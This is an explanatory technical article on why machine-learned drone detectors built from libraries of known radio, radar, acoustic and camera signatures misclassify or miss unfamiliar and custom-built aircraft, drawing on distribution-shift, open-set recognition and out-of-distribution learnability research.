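# Why drone detectors trained on known signatures fail on unfamiliar and custom-built aircraft

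## How learned drone detectors use a library of known signatures

A drone detector combines one or more sensors with software that determines whether a small unmanned aircraft is nearby. Airports and other guarded sites need one because ordinary air-surveillance radar is poor at detecting drones, which are small and slow, fly low, and reflect about as much radar energy as a bird. Much of the software is now built with machine learning rather than hand-written rules for what a drone looks or sounds like. Engineers collect and label recordings of drones, then use them to train a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable values. Training changes those values until the program's outputs agree with the labels.

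An aircraft's *signature* is the measurable pattern a sensor uses to recognise it, such as its radio bursts, rotor sound, radar echo or outline. A *signature library* is a collection of labelled recordings of known aircraft, which engineers use either as a reference for matching or as training material. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Why counter-drone systems need to detect what they don't recognize* describes how engineers record radio signals from different drones, study them and add them to a database, which software later compares with new activity. Meanwhile, new products keep reaching the market, and some operators modify their aircraft or build their own. An *unfamiliar* aircraft is one whose signature, as a given sensor picks it up, matches nothing in the library. The same aircraft can therefore be familiar to a camera but unfamiliar to a radar, if the library holds photographs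 of it but no radar echoes.

### What each sensor measures

A radio sensor receives the signals that most consumer and professional drones exchange with a controller on the ground, usually around 2.4 or 5.8 GHz, in bands that Wi-Fi also uses. The controller sends commands in short bursts that hop between frequencies, and the drone sends back camera pictures in wider, longer transmissions. *RFUAV* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured these links for 37 types of drone. Bursts lasted from 0.25 to 10.73 milliseconds, and the hopping pattern repeated every 5 milliseconds on one system and every 480 on another. Several systems had no clear period. *RFUAV* calls the full set of such measurements an "RF drone fingerprint".

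The receiver, though, measures the radio link, not the aircraft. Upadhyay, Paudyal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Controller-Only False Confirmation in Passive RF UAV Link Detection*. They recorded three commercial drones indoors in three conditions: everything off, controller on with the aircraft off, and controller linked to a live aircraft. They trained a detector on the first and last conditions, and it told those two apart almost perfectly. But it also reported a linked aircraft in 30 of 60 scans in which only the controller was on. They note that other detectors may behave differently. The near-perfect score did not reflect this problem because controller-only scans were missing from both the training data and the data used to calculate the score.

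Radar transmits its own radio waves and measures the echo. A moving target shifts the frequency of that echo, which is the Doppler effect, and Khawaja, Ezuma and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Detection, Classification, and Tracking of Aerial Threats*, give the size of the shift as

$$f_d = \frac{2v\cos\alpha}{\lambda},$$

where *v* is the target's speed, *α* the angle between its path and the line to the radar, and *λ* the radar's wavelength. A drone flying straight at a 24 GHz radar at 10 metres a second produces a shift of about 1.6 kHz.

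The rotors add a more useful signal, called *micro-Doppler*. Their blades move far faster than the body, toward the radar on one side of each turn and away from it on the other, which adds frequencies on either side of the main shift. *Radar micro-Doppler signatures of drones and birds at K-band and W-band* (Rahman and Robertson, 2018) describes a common quadcopter with 13-centimetre blades turning 100 times a second. The largest shift from the blades is (4π*L*Ω/*λ*) cos *β*, where *L* is the blade length, Ω the turns per second, *λ* the radar wavelength and *β* the elevation angle. For a 24 GHz radar, this comes to 13 kHz. The four birds of prey in the study flapped at most about ten times a second, so a bird's echo looks quite different. However, the drone's plastic blades returned about 30 decibels less than its body, or a thousandth of the power.

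With enough frequency resolution, the Doppler spread from a drone's rotor blades separates into lines. *Second-Order Characterization of Micro Doppler Radar Signatures of Drone Swarms* (Westerkam, Damkjær and colleagues, 2025) derives the positions of these lines, assuming for simplicity that there is no noise, no clutter and no body in the way. The spacing between lines equals the number of blades times the rotation rate. The total width grows with blade length and rotor speed, and shrinks as the radar wavelength increases. For two 21-centimetre blades turning about 83 times a second under a 3-centimetre radar, the lines are about 166 Hz apart and extend about 7.3 kHz to either side.

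A drone's signature depends on the radar as well as the aircraft, because the formula includes the radar's wavelength as well as the blade length. The time between radar sweeps also matters. In Rahman and Robertson's recordings, a 94 GHz radar that sent out a pulse-like sweep every 80.5 microseconds, too slowly to follow the blades, showed a DJI Phantom 3 with a diffuse smear around it. A second radar at the same frequency swept every 20 microseconds and showed the same model with sharp vertical streaks, one for each flash of a blade.

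Microphones pick up the hum of a drone's propellers and motors. They are cheap and need no line of sight, but their range is short. *Improving Acoustic Drone Detection Generalization Through Pretraining and Data Augmentation* (Reuter, Ohlenbusch and Rollwage, 2026) describes a compact acoustic detector and reports how well it worked at different distances. At a 1% false-positive rate, the better versions flagged about 99% of one-second clips of drones within 50 metres, 52% to 58% at 100 to 150 metres, and almost none beyond 200 metres.

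Cameras record a drone's outline and movement. *Drone Detection with Event Cameras* (2025) lists visible-light, thermal and short-wave infrared cameras, and focuses on event cameras, whose pixels respond only to changes in brightness. Camera images are the easiest of these records for a person to check. However, Rostami, Faysal and colleagues (2026) note in *CageDroneRF*'s comparison of sensor types that cameras need a clear view and decent conditions, and that birds cause many false alarms.

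### Reading a signal and classifying it

The U.S. Department of Homeland Security defines detection as a declaration that a drone or candidate target is in a sensor's presence. Tracking, classification and identification follow, in that order. Classification determines the type of drone, and identification, in the strict sense, determines which individual aircraft it is. Papers on radio sensing often use "identification" more loosely to mean naming the drone's model.

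Learned detectors tend to be less accurate when they have to identify a drone in more detail. The survey *Securing the Skies* (2025) lists a neural network from 2020 that was 99.8% accurate at detecting whether a drone was present, 85.8% when it also had to identify which of three models it was, and 59.2% when it had to identify the flight mode as well. All three figures come from the same recordings, so a reported accuracy means little unless the reader knows which task it measures.

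A receiver can read some drone signals directly. *Dim and Small Target Detection for Drone Broadcast Frames* (2025) explains that remote-identification rules require drones to broadcast their identity and position regularly, with no obligation to encrypt either. The manufacturer DJI has a similar broadcast, and Bender (2022), in *DJI drone IDs are not encrypted*, built a working receiver for it from inexpensive radio hardware. Such a decoder searches for a known message format and returns nothing unless it finds a match, in which case the decoded message leaves little doubt about which drone sent it.

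According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Guide for the Science of Counter UAS Operations*, "signal fingerprinting" compares only a signal's physical properties, such as frequency, power and timing, with a library of known drone signatures. This matching is looser because it doesn't read the message the signal carries. If the software limits how far a signal may differ from its nearest entry, it can report that there is no match, so the operator at least knows that an unusual signal is present.

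Once training is over, a trained classifier no longer consults the library's recordings. It relies on the network values adjusted during training, which divide all possible inputs among the classes it was trained on. A *closed-set classifier* must assign every input to one of those classes. Even when an input fits none of them, the classifier still produces a list of scores, and the top score may be high. It therefore labels an unfamiliar aircraft as a known model or, if the classes include one for empty air, as no drone. The first error still raises an alarm, though with the wrong name, while the second is a miss that nobody learns of. *Open-set recognition* tries to give a classifier a way to reject inputs that belong to none of its classes.

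### From radio samples to an alarm

Take a single radio recording and the processing settings that Rostami and colleagues published for their own library. The receiver measures the incoming wave 20 million times a second and stores each measurement as a pair of numbers, which together give the wave's strength and phase. A raw stream like this looks much like noise. To bring out its structure, the software applies a short-time Fourier transform:

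$$X(m,k)=\sum_{n=0}^{N-1} w[n]\,x[mH+n]\,\exp\left(-\frac{2\pi i\,nk}{N}\right)$$

Here *x* is the stream of samples, *N* the length of a slice, *H* the step from one slice to the next, *m* the number of the slice, *k* the number of the frequency and *i* the square root of −1. The window *w* fades each slice in and out so that its cut ends do not create false frequencies. The software takes a short slice, measures how much of each frequency it contains, steps forward and repeats. It then squares the magnitude of each *X* to get power, converts the result to decibels, and plots it as a *spectrogram*, with time along one axis, frequency along the other and colour for strength.

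With 1,024 samples to a slice, each slice lasts about 51 microseconds and the frequencies lie about 19.5 kHz apart. Neighbouring slices share 128 samples, and 1,500 slices make one picture covering roughly 67 milliseconds. A picture that long holds 13 cycles of the fastest hopping pattern that Shi and colleagues measured, but only about a seventh of a cycle of the slowest. Longer slices would separate frequencies better but blur the timing. The engineers' choice of these settings affects every signature in the library.

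On such a picture, a drone's video link appears as a dense, wide block that continues from one edge to the other. *A labeled RF signal dataset for UAV detection and classification* (Mgannem, Aloui and colleagues, 2026) contrasts it with Wi-Fi, whose wide blocks come and go with traffic, and with Bluetooth, which appears as scattered narrow dashes. A network has to learn these differences, often when all three signals overlap.

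The network takes in the spectrogram as an image and reduces it, layer by layer, to an *embedding*, a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers. A last layer turns the embedding into one score per class, and a standard final step, the softmax, rescales the scores so that they are positive and add up to one. Shi and colleagues use two networks. The first draws boxes around anything in the spectrogram that resembles a drone signal, and the second classifies the signal in each box by type.

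In the last step, the system compares the network's score for "drone" with a threshold. A score of 0.83 raises an alarm if the threshold is 0.7, but not if it is 0.9. The network does not set the threshold. Reuter and colleagues, for example, chose theirs after training by running the detector on recordings without drones and picking the value at which 1% of those recordings triggered an alarm.

When Upadhyay and colleagues added controller-only scans to the training data and tightened the rule for confirming an aircraft, false confirmations of a lone controller fell from 35% to 5%, but correct confirmations of real links also fell, from 90% to 40%. Their system had a third possible output, "defer", which it used on 42% of all scans. Deferring avoids a forced guess, but somebody has to deal with the deferred cases.

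### Hits, misses and the false-alarm budget

Suppose a tester runs a detector on 1,000 one-second recordings, 100 of them with a drone.

| | Drone present | No drone |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 | 9 |
| No alarm | 10 | 891 |

Suppose a detector is tested on 100 drone recordings and 900 drone-free recordings, and it flags 90 of the first group and 9 of the second. Its *true-positive rate*, or *recall*, is the share of drone recordings it flags, which is 90%. Its *miss rate* is the remaining 10%. Its *false-positive rate* is the share of drone-free recordings it flags, which is 1%. *Precision* is the share of alarms that are correct, here 90 of 99, or about 91%. The *F1 score* is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, an average that drops sharply when either is low, and here it is 0.90. Accuracy, the share of all recordings labeled correctly, is 98.1%. It is the least informative of these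 measures, since a detector that never raised an alarm would score 90%.

On a roof, the same detector makes one decision a second, or 3,600 an hour, so a 1% false-positive rate gives 36 false alarms an hour. If one drone passes in that hour and stays in range for ten seconds, the detector flags about nine of those seconds. Nine correct alarms against 36 false ones is a precision of 20%. Precision was 91% in the test, and it is lower here only because drones are rarer, as they are at most sites on most days.

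Engineers therefore speak of a false-alarm budget, the number of false alarms that operators will tolerate before they stop paying attention. Limiting false alarms to one a day, at one decision a second, would require a false-positive rate of about 0.001%. Reuter and colleagues calculate the number of false alarms per hour and concede that a 1% rate may be too high for a microphone used alone. They expect real systems to reduce the number by merging neighbouring seconds into single events or by checking one sensor against another.

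False alarms also cluster around particular sounds. At the threshold meant to allow a 1% false-alarm rate, the fullest version of that acoustic detector flagged about 17% of washing-machine clips, 16% of chainsaw clips and 14% of insect clips. A site where such sounds are common could quickly exceed its false-alarm limit. That limit also restricts how far a site can lower the threshold to detect unfamiliar aircraft that score poorly, because each reduction lets in more false alarms.

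Detectors that draw boxes on photographs or spectrograms are usually scored by a different measure, *mean average precision* (mAP). A box counts as correct if it overlaps the hand-drawn box enough. A common rule is that the shared area must be at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. Lowering the detector's confidence threshold traces a curve of precision against recall for each class. The area under that curve is the average precision, and mAP is its mean over all classes. mAP is useful for comparing models, but an operator can't use it to predict how many alarms to expect, because it isn't calculated at a single confidence threshold.

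### What the public libraries contain

Academic work on radio detection relies heavily on public libraries of drone signals, and the early ones were very small. *DroneRF dataset* (Allahham, Al-Sa'd and colleagues, 2019) contains laboratory recordings of three drones: a Parrot Bebop, a Parrot AR and a DJI Phantom. It has 227 segments, 41 of them without a drone, with about five seconds of signal for each flight mode. The segments total less than a minute.

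DroneRF and the other datasets from before 2025 are now dated, but much of the field's reputation for high accuracy rests on them. *Robust Low-Cost Drone Detection and Classification in Low SNR Environments* (2024) notes that accuracies on DroneRF are generally close to 100%. According to *Securing the Skies*, accuracy had reached 99.5% by 2023 even on the ten-way classification of type and flight mode, where the 2020 network had done poorly. However, DroneRF contains so little recording that this figure is evidence only about three aircraft in one room. The 2024 paper also notes that DroneDetect, another early dataset, has no recordings without drones, so researchers cannot use it alone to measure false alarms. *Hierarchical Learning Framework for UAV Detection and Identification* (2021) filled part of that gap with CardRF, which includes Wi-Fi and Bluetooth devices alongside drones and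 their controllers.

The classes in a signature library can be coarse. Yu's *DroneRFb-Spectra*, released in 2024, sorts 14,460 spectrograms into seven brands. Several of these, including Futaba and FrSky, are known for remote controls that hobbyists pair with airframes they choose themselves. A label in a radio library often identifies the transmitter but gives little information about the aircraft.

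Newer libraries are much larger, but not all of them cover a wider range of aircraft. *A Multi-Scenario UAV RF Dataset with Real-World Acquisition and Signal Processing Benchmarking* (Zheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains recordings of 26 individual aircraft, all made by DJI, across different days, heights, speeds and receivers. *A2A-UAV* (2026) combines radio recordings with radar, thermal and ordinary camera data, collected air-to-air from a drone in flight.

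| Library | Source | Aircraft covered | Setting for the radio recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| DroneRF, 2019 | Allahham and colleagues | 3 models | One laboratory |
| DroneRFb-Spectra, 2024 | Yu | 7 brands | Urban |
| RFUAV, 2025 | Shi and colleagues | 37 types | Transmitter wired to the receiver or close beside it |
| CageDroneRF, 2026 | Rostami and colleagues | 23 models | Shielded enclosure, and outdoors |
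| DRFF-R2, 2026 | Zheng and colleagues | 8 models | Outdoors and indoors |
| Unnamed set, 2026 | Mgannem and colleagues | 1 model | Indoors and outdoors |
| A2A-UAV, 2026 | *A2A-UAV* | 13 models | Air to air |

A large library can still cover few types of drone. Mgannem and colleagues labelled 6,842 spectrograms by hand, but all the drone signals in them came from a single DJI Phantom 4 Pro. RFUAV has the most drone types of any library in the table. The RFUAV paper put the number of models on the market at the time at over 60, not counting home-made drones.

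In *A2A-UAV*'s radio test, five standard image networks identified the correct drone model between 52% and 69% of the time, even though they had trained on every model in the test. *A2A-UAV*'s thirteen models in flight are harder to tell apart than DroneRF's three in a laboratory, so the drop from DroneRF's near-perfect scores has more than one cause. Still, the drop suggests that the older scores depended heavily on easy recordings.

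Zheng and colleagues argue against merging all these libraries to solve the coverage problem. The sets differ in receiver, surroundings and signal settings as well as in aircraft, and those inconsistencies undermine any comparison across them. A network trained on the merged data could score well by learning to recognize which laboratory made each recording.

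## What learning theory predicts for an unfamiliar aircraft

A network that has learned to recognise laboratories will still pass any test made from those laboratories' recordings. Most guarantees in machine learning have the same limitation, because they assume that recordings in use come from the same *distribution* as the training recordings, meaning roughly that each kind of recording is as common in one as in the other. When that holds, the error rate on a reasonably large test set is a good estimate of the error rate in use. *Distribution shift* is any departure from this assumption, and theory is much more useful for some kinds of shift than for others.

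### Three kinds of shift, and a case that is not one

Known aircraft can appear under new conditions. A library may hold a recording of a drone made in a quiet laboratory, while the detector has to find the same model over a street full of Wi-Fi or through a different receiver. The same labels still apply, but the recordings for each label look different. Much of the theory also assumes *covariate shift*, which means that the inputs change but the correct label for any given input stays the same. Breitholtz and Johansson (2023) point out in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks* that nobody can verify this assumption statistically.

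The mix of known aircraft can also change. Suppose a library holds equal numbers of recordings of types A and B, and a pattern appears in 20% of A's recordings and 30% of B's. Within the library, a recording with that pattern comes from B 60% of the time. At a site where nine flights in ten are type A, it comes from B only about 14% of the time (0.1 × 0.3 against 0.9 × 0.2), so the best guess switches from B to A even though neither aircraft has changed. An engineer who knows the new proportions can correct for this without retraining, by multiplying each class's predicted probability by its new share, dividing by its old one and rescaling the results to add up to one. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) has separate terms in its error bound for changed features and changed class proportions, which makes sense because the two problems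 have different remedies.

That correction doesn't work for an aircraft type missing from the library. The type's old share is zero, so the correction would require dividing by zero, and the classifier has no score for that type to correct.

A new condition is not always easy to distinguish from a new class. In *Incremental Learning-Based Open-Set Classification of Unknown UAVs via RF Signal Semantics*, Liu, Meer and colleagues (2026) used software to group radio recordings of drones it had not trained on, and one drone model dominated two separate groups. They attribute this to the different signals it produces when hovering, recording and navigating. A known drone operating in an unrecorded mode may therefore differ from the training data as much as a new model does.

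When an aircraft gives off nothing the sensor measures, the detector misses it because of the sensor, not because of a failure of learning. A passive radio receiver cannot register an aircraft that isn't transmitting, and a microphone cannot register one that is out of earshot. The recording then has the same distribution as a recording of empty air, so any detector's true-positive rate for that aircraft equals its false-positive rate, perhaps 1%. No amount of training data can raise one rate without the other, so only a different sensor can help.

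### Forced choices

Even if the sensor picks up an unfamiliar aircraft, a type classifier will give it the wrong name, and a drone-or-background detector may label it as background and raise no alert. A library lookup can at least return no match, but in a city many harmless signals won't match anything either.

The survey *Learning and the Unknown* argues that it is not enough to add a background class for everything else, or to reject any input the classifier is unsure about. Engineers can fill a background class only with backgrounds they have recorded, and the classifier may be confident about an unknown input.

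The second point follows from the softmax, the step that turns a network's scores into probabilities. For *K* classes with scores *s*₁ to *s*ₖ, where *k* runs up to *K*, it is

$$p_k=\frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{s_j}}.$$

Suppose a classifier knows three drone types and gives them scores of 4, 1 and 0 for an aircraft that is none of the three. The exponentials of these scores are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, so the classifier assigns the first type a probability of 54.6 out of 58.3, or about 94%. If the scores double to 8, 2 and 0, that probability rises to 99.7%.

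The 94% is a probability calculated on the assumption that the aircraft is one of the three types, and the formula makes no allowance for that assumption being false. The formula also uses only the differences between scores. Subtracting 100 from every score still gives 94%, so even if very low scores did indicate a poor fit to every class, the softmax would discard that information. Liu and colleagues describe this kind of overconfident wrong answer as a common failing of closed-set radio classifiers. For this reason, some rejection rules measure distances in the embedding instead of using the softmax.

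### Confidence far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that confidence rises as inputs become stranger in ReLU networks, a very common family. A detector built on such a network therefore may not report low confidence when it encounters an unfamiliar aircraft.

These networks are built from units called ReLUs, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and inside each region its scores are a linear function of the input, *Vx* + *a*. When almost any input *x* is multiplied by a growing number *α*, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves, because the number of regions is finite. The scores are then *αVx* + *a*, so the gap between the top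 score and the rest grows in proportion to *α*, and the softmax pushes the top probability towards 100%. In the three-type example, leaving out the constant *a*, tripling the scores gives a top probability of 99.99%. The proof requires only that no two classes have identical weights within a region.

Hein and colleagues conclude that dividing all the scores by a constant before the softmax, a popular way to reduce confidence, cannot catch these inputs, because the gap between scores eventually exceeds any constant. Refusing to classify below some level of confidence cannot catch them either.

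The theorem's relevance to drones is less clear. It requires inputs that can grow without limit, and Hein and colleagues note that it does not directly apply to images, whose pixel values have a fixed range. Many drone detectors also use inputs with a fixed range. Liu and colleagues, for instance, rescale their spectrograms to lie between 0 and 1. Multiplying raw radio samples by *α* just represents the same transmission arriving more strongly, which isn't how one aircraft differs from another. The theorem therefore doesn't predict the score of a new quadcopter, though it does remove any general reason to expect a low score.

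Overconfidence can be avoided. The same paper proves that radial basis function networks, whose scores fade with distance from stored examples, assign nearly equal probabilities to all classes when the input is far from every stored example. For ordinary networks, Hein and colleagues added noise images to the training data and penalised confident answers on those images. This lowered confidence on unrelated sets of real images as well as on noise, but developers still have to choose what kind of noise to train on.

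### A bound on the error in a new domain

Theory has most to say about known aircraft in a new place. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, studied classifiers with two possible answers that train in one domain, the source, and work in another, the target. One of their examples is a spam filter trained on some people's email and then given to a new user. For a drone detector, the source *S* is the library and the target *T* is the site. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, every classifier *h* in a given family satisfies

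$$\varepsilon_T(h)\;\le\;\varepsilon_S(h)+\tfrac12\,\hat D(S,T)+4\sqrt{\frac{2d\log(2m)+\log(2/\delta)}{m}}+\lambda .$$

The left side is the error rate at the site, and *ε*ₛ(*h*) is the error rate on the library's distribution. *D̂* is the divergence between the two domains, estimated from *m* unlabelled recordings from each. The square-root term allows for sampling error in that estimate and grows with *d*, the VC dimension of the classifier family, which measures how flexible its classifiers are. *λ* is the lowest combined error that any single classifier in the family achieves over both domains.

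The divergence is twice the largest gap, over all pairs of classifiers in the family, between how often the two disagree in the library and how often they disagree at the site. If two detectors disagree on 1% of library recordings and 40% of site recordings, half the divergence is at least 0.39. The library's labels provide little basis for choosing between these two detectors. But exactly one is wrong wherever they disagree, so at least one of them must be wrong on at least 20% of site recordings.

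To prove the bound, let *h*\* be the classifier with the lowest combined error on the two domains. At the site, *h* can be wrong only where *h*\* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement rate at the site exceeds their rate in the library by at most half the divergence, and in the library they disagree only where one of them is wrong. Adding *h*\*'s error at the site, half the divergence, and both classifiers' errors in the library gives the bound, apart from the allowance for chance.

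When *λ* is large, no classifier in the family works both on the training library and at the new site. For example, a certain burst pattern might always come from a drone in flight in the library but from toys on the ground at the site. Any detector that classifies the pattern correctly in one place will then misclassify it in the other. The lone controllers that Upadhyay and colleagues' detector misclassified may be such a case, because stricter training also made it miss many real aircraft.

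This bound covers an unfamiliar aircraft only if the task is to tell drones from background. A new type still belongs in the drone class, and its difference from the training data adds to the divergence. A type classifier can't label it correctly because the type isn't on its list. If 10% of a site's drone recordings come from unlisted types, the classifier gets at least 10% of those drone recordings wrong, however it is trained.

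Ben-David and colleagues estimated the divergence by training a second classifier to tell source examples from target examples. The better it does, the further apart the domains are. They tested this on Amazon reviews by training classifiers on other product categories to tell praise from complaint in clothing reviews, and the more distant categories led to more errors. They also calculated that, with the flexibility and divergence set close to those of the reviews, the bound was lowest when the source data was ignored once there were about 3,130 labelled target examples, even if the source data was infinite. By the same reasoning, a large library recorded elsewhere may be less useful to a site than a modest number of its own recordings.

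### How loose the bounds are

Ben-David and colleagues did not present these curves as predictions of the actual error. For books and DVDs, the distance term alone was well above one half, the error rate of random guessing. The bound is much looser for neural networks. With a VC dimension of one million, which is modest for a network, and a million recordings from each domain, the square-root term is about 21.5. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so a bound this large gives no information about how well the network will perform.

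Breitholtz and Johansson reviewed 25 bounds of this general kind and found that none of the original papers had calculated its bound in full. They tested four on digit images and X-rays, under conditions chosen to be favourable, and all four exceeded 100% error. Some became informative after the researchers used part of the training data to choose the starting point from which the bound measures the rest of training.

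Newer methods bound the error of only the classifier in use, rather than every classifier in its family. *ODD* (Mishra and Liu, 2025) builds on work by Rosenfeld and Garg, who train a second network, the "critic", to agree with the classifier on source data and disagree with it as much as possible on target data. The extra disagreement estimates the largest plausible rise in error from source to target. *ODD* stops the critic from disagreeing where the domains overlap, which tightens the estimate. These bounds are usually informative and seldom wrong, but they assume that the same labelling rule holds in both domains. They also need unlabelled target recordings, which nobody has before an unfamiliar aircraft's first visit.

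In *Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) work without target data and state that generalising to unrestricted new domains is infeasible. They therefore assume that every new domain stays close to a reference, which is the average over all the domains that might occur. A number *C* measures how far domains may stray from it. A site whose recordings all fall evenly within one tenth of the reference has a *C* of 10. If a site gives any probability to recordings that have none under the reference, the assumption fails and no value of *C* describes the site. The theory therefore applies to a new signature only if the reference already allowed for something like it. The assumption concerns embeddings rather than raw recordings, so whether it holds depends largely on where the network places the new aircraft.

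### Shortcuts

An ordinary recording artefact is enough to produce two detectors that agree on the library and disagree at the site. Suppose engineers made every drone recording with one receiver and every drone-free recording with another, and the first receiver leaves a faint constant line across each spectrogram. One detector could use the drones' hopping patterns and another could use the line, and both would score perfectly on the library. At a site with the second receiver, the line-based detector would miss every drone, while with the first it would raise alarms constantly, even when no drone was present.

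*Shortcut learning* means relying on a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no lasting connection with it. Training only reduces errors on the labels, so a network that can already classify signals by the line need not learn the hopping patterns too. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) summarises research showing that networks tend to use easier features, including the background of an image, when those are enough to classify correctly. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* adds that minimising source error alone can widen the mismatch with a new domain by encouraging shortcuts.

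Drone recordings are prone to this because they are made in sessions. *EchoHawk* (2026), which covers acoustic detection, points out that clips cut from one session share the same background, recording channel and individual drone, with the drone in nearly the same state. A classifier can learn to recognize which session a clip belongs to and infer the label from that. If a random split puts clips from every session in both the training and test data, this shortcut raises the test score.

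*How Much Do RF Drone Benchmarks Overstate?* (2026) bases its analysis on a classical result by Thomas Cover about how easily a flat boundary can separate points with two labels. If *N* points are in general position in a space of *n* dimensions, and *N* is no larger than *n*, a flat boundary can separate them under any assignment of the labels. At *N* = 2*n*, it can still do so for half of all assignments. A library of 40 sessions is well below this limit for a network with an embedding of 256 numbers. If each session forms a tight cluster, the last layer can sort the sessions into drone and background whatever their labels are, without using any feature of a drone.

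Keeping whole sessions out of training exposes that kind of memorising. It would not expose a detector that relies on the receiver's line, because the line appears in every drone session. Withholding a drone type would not expose it either if the withheld drone was recorded through the same receiver. The detector would flag the "unfamiliar" aircraft every time because of the line, and its score would be misleadingly high.

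### Open-space risk

A boundary between known classes also has to go somewhere in regions where the library has no recordings at all. Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2013), in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, call this *open space* and propose a measure of how much of it a classifier claims for a class:

$$R_O(f)=\frac{\int_O f(x)\,dx}{\int_{S_O} f(x)\,dx}.$$

Here *f*(*x*) is 1 where the classifier assigns the class and 0 elsewhere. *S*ₒ is a large ball that contains all the training examples of the class, and *O* is the part of the ball far from those examples. The ratio is the share of the region assigned to the class that lies far from its training examples.

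In two dimensions, suppose one drone type's recordings fill a disc of radius 1 inside a disc of radius 10. A straight boundary that assigns half the large disc to that type gives it an area of 50π, of which the recordings cover only π, so the open-space risk is 98%. A closed boundary of radius 1.2 around the recordings reduces the risk to about 31%. Scheirer and colleagues illustrate the first kind of boundary with an image classifier that separates dogs from birds and frogs. It labels a raccoon as a dog because nothing limits how far the dog region extends.

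Shrinking the boundary makes a detector more likely to reject known aircraft under new conditions, such as a familiar model on a noisy day. Loosening it makes the detector more likely to accept unfamiliar aircraft as known. The formal definition of open-set recognition therefore minimises open-space risk and ordinary training error together. How tight the boundary should be depends on how much familiar signatures vary from day to day compared with how far unfamiliar ones lie from them.

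Scheirer and colleagues treat detection as open-set recognition with a single class of interest, where the danger is an unseen *negative*, something harmless that the detector mistakes for its target. For a plain drone detector, however, an unfamiliar drone is an unseen *positive*. Closing the boundary tightly around known drones would reduce false alarms but make the detector more likely to miss the new aircraft. Limiting both classes and labelling the space between them "unknown" would help, but unfamiliar birds and machinery would also fall into that space, so this third output adds false alarms.

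Scheirer and colleagues also define the *openness* of a problem:

$$1-\sqrt{\frac{2\times\text{training classes}}{\text{testing classes}+\text{target classes}}},$$

where the target classes are the ones the system has to identify. A library of three drones facing a market of 60 has an openness of about 69%. With 37 types it is about 13%. The figure counts classes without regard to how different they are, and it leaves out custom-built aircraft unless somebody estimates their number. Open-space risk has a similar weakness, since it depends on the size of the ball and counts regions that no real aircraft would ever produce. Its inventors describe the formula as only one possibility.

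### When a detector cannot learn to reject the unknown

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues examined whether any algorithm could learn to recognise unknown inputs from known examples alone. They extended the answer in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024). "Learnable" means that as the library of known examples grows, the algorithm's error approaches the lowest that its family of classifiers can achieve, whatever the unknown inputs are.

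If known and unknown inputs overlap, detection is not learnable in this sense. Suppose a known drone and an unfamiliar one can both produce the same recording. The detector should accept that recording as known if unfamiliar drones are rare and reject it if they are common. The library contains only known drones, so enlarging it gives no information about how common unfamiliar ones are. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) uses a definition in which the algorithm knows the share of unknowns in advance. Some overlapping cases become learnable under that definition, though the best achievable error may still be high.

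Fang and colleagues also proved that detection can remain unlearnable even when known and unknown inputs never overlap. Any finite library of recordings leaves gaps, and an unknown aircraft's signature could fall in any of them. For the fully connected networks they analysed, detection in this general setting is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Garov and Chaudhuri strengthened the negative result, disproving one of Fang and colleagues' conjectures in doing so, and then looked for extra assumptions that would make detection learnable.

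The simplest assumption is that every unknown input lies more than some distance *τ* from every known one. The algorithm can then accept any input within *τ* of a library recording and reject the rest. It never accepts an unknown input, and it wrongly rejects fewer known inputs as the library grows. If the known inputs also fit within a region of limited size, a fixed number of recordings is always enough. That number can be enormous, since dividing each of ten dimensions into ten steps gives ten billion cells to fill. Another workable assumption is that the density of known or unknown inputs changes smoothly from place to place.

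Fang and colleagues arrive at a related requirement called compatibility. For a given set of known classes, there must be a single classifier that is close to the best possible on the known inputs and on every unknown that might occur. They conclude that nobody should expect one detection algorithm to work universally. Their results are more encouraging for "far" unknowns, such as images that differ clearly from the known ones in both subject and style.

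Unfamiliar drones mostly pose the harder, "near" kind of out-of-distribution problem. *Near Out-of-Distribution Detection for Low-Resolution Radar Micro-Doppler Signatures* (Bauw, Velasco-Forero and colleagues, 2022) classes telling aircraft apart by radar as a near problem and picking out weather clutter as a far one. A new quadcopter is likely to resemble older quadcopters more than it resembles rain, so it is hard to recognise as new, though it may be fairly easy to recognise as a drone.

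These impossibility results cover every mathematically possible unknown, but real aircraft vary far less. A new rotorcraft still has turning blades, so its Doppler spread still depends on blade length and rotation rate. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detection methods may work reasonably well in practice because real data has helpful properties of this sort. Whether those properties hold for a particular sensor and network has to be measured.

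### Novelty depends on the sensor

All these results are about recordings, while people who speak of a "new drone" usually mean a new aircraft, which can still produce a familiar recording. For example, a custom-built airframe may carry a common commercial radio, so its radio signature is familiar even though its appearance on camera is not. The radio detector raises an alarm but identifies the aircraft as the model that usually carries that radio. No rejection rule can correct this error, because nothing in the signal is new. A familiar-looking aircraft can also produce an unfamiliar signal. Liu and colleagues list firmware updates among the causes of new or modified types, so an update may make an aircraft unfamiliar to a receiver without changing its appearance.

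Bauw and colleagues observe that two ships with similar hulls and superstructures can return similar radar echoes even if their purpose and deck equipment are completely different, and that the same is true of helicopters, planes and drones. If two aircraft produce the same distribution of echoes, they overlap totally in Fang and colleagues' sense. The radar then cannot tell them apart, however large its library is, though a second radar at another wavelength might.

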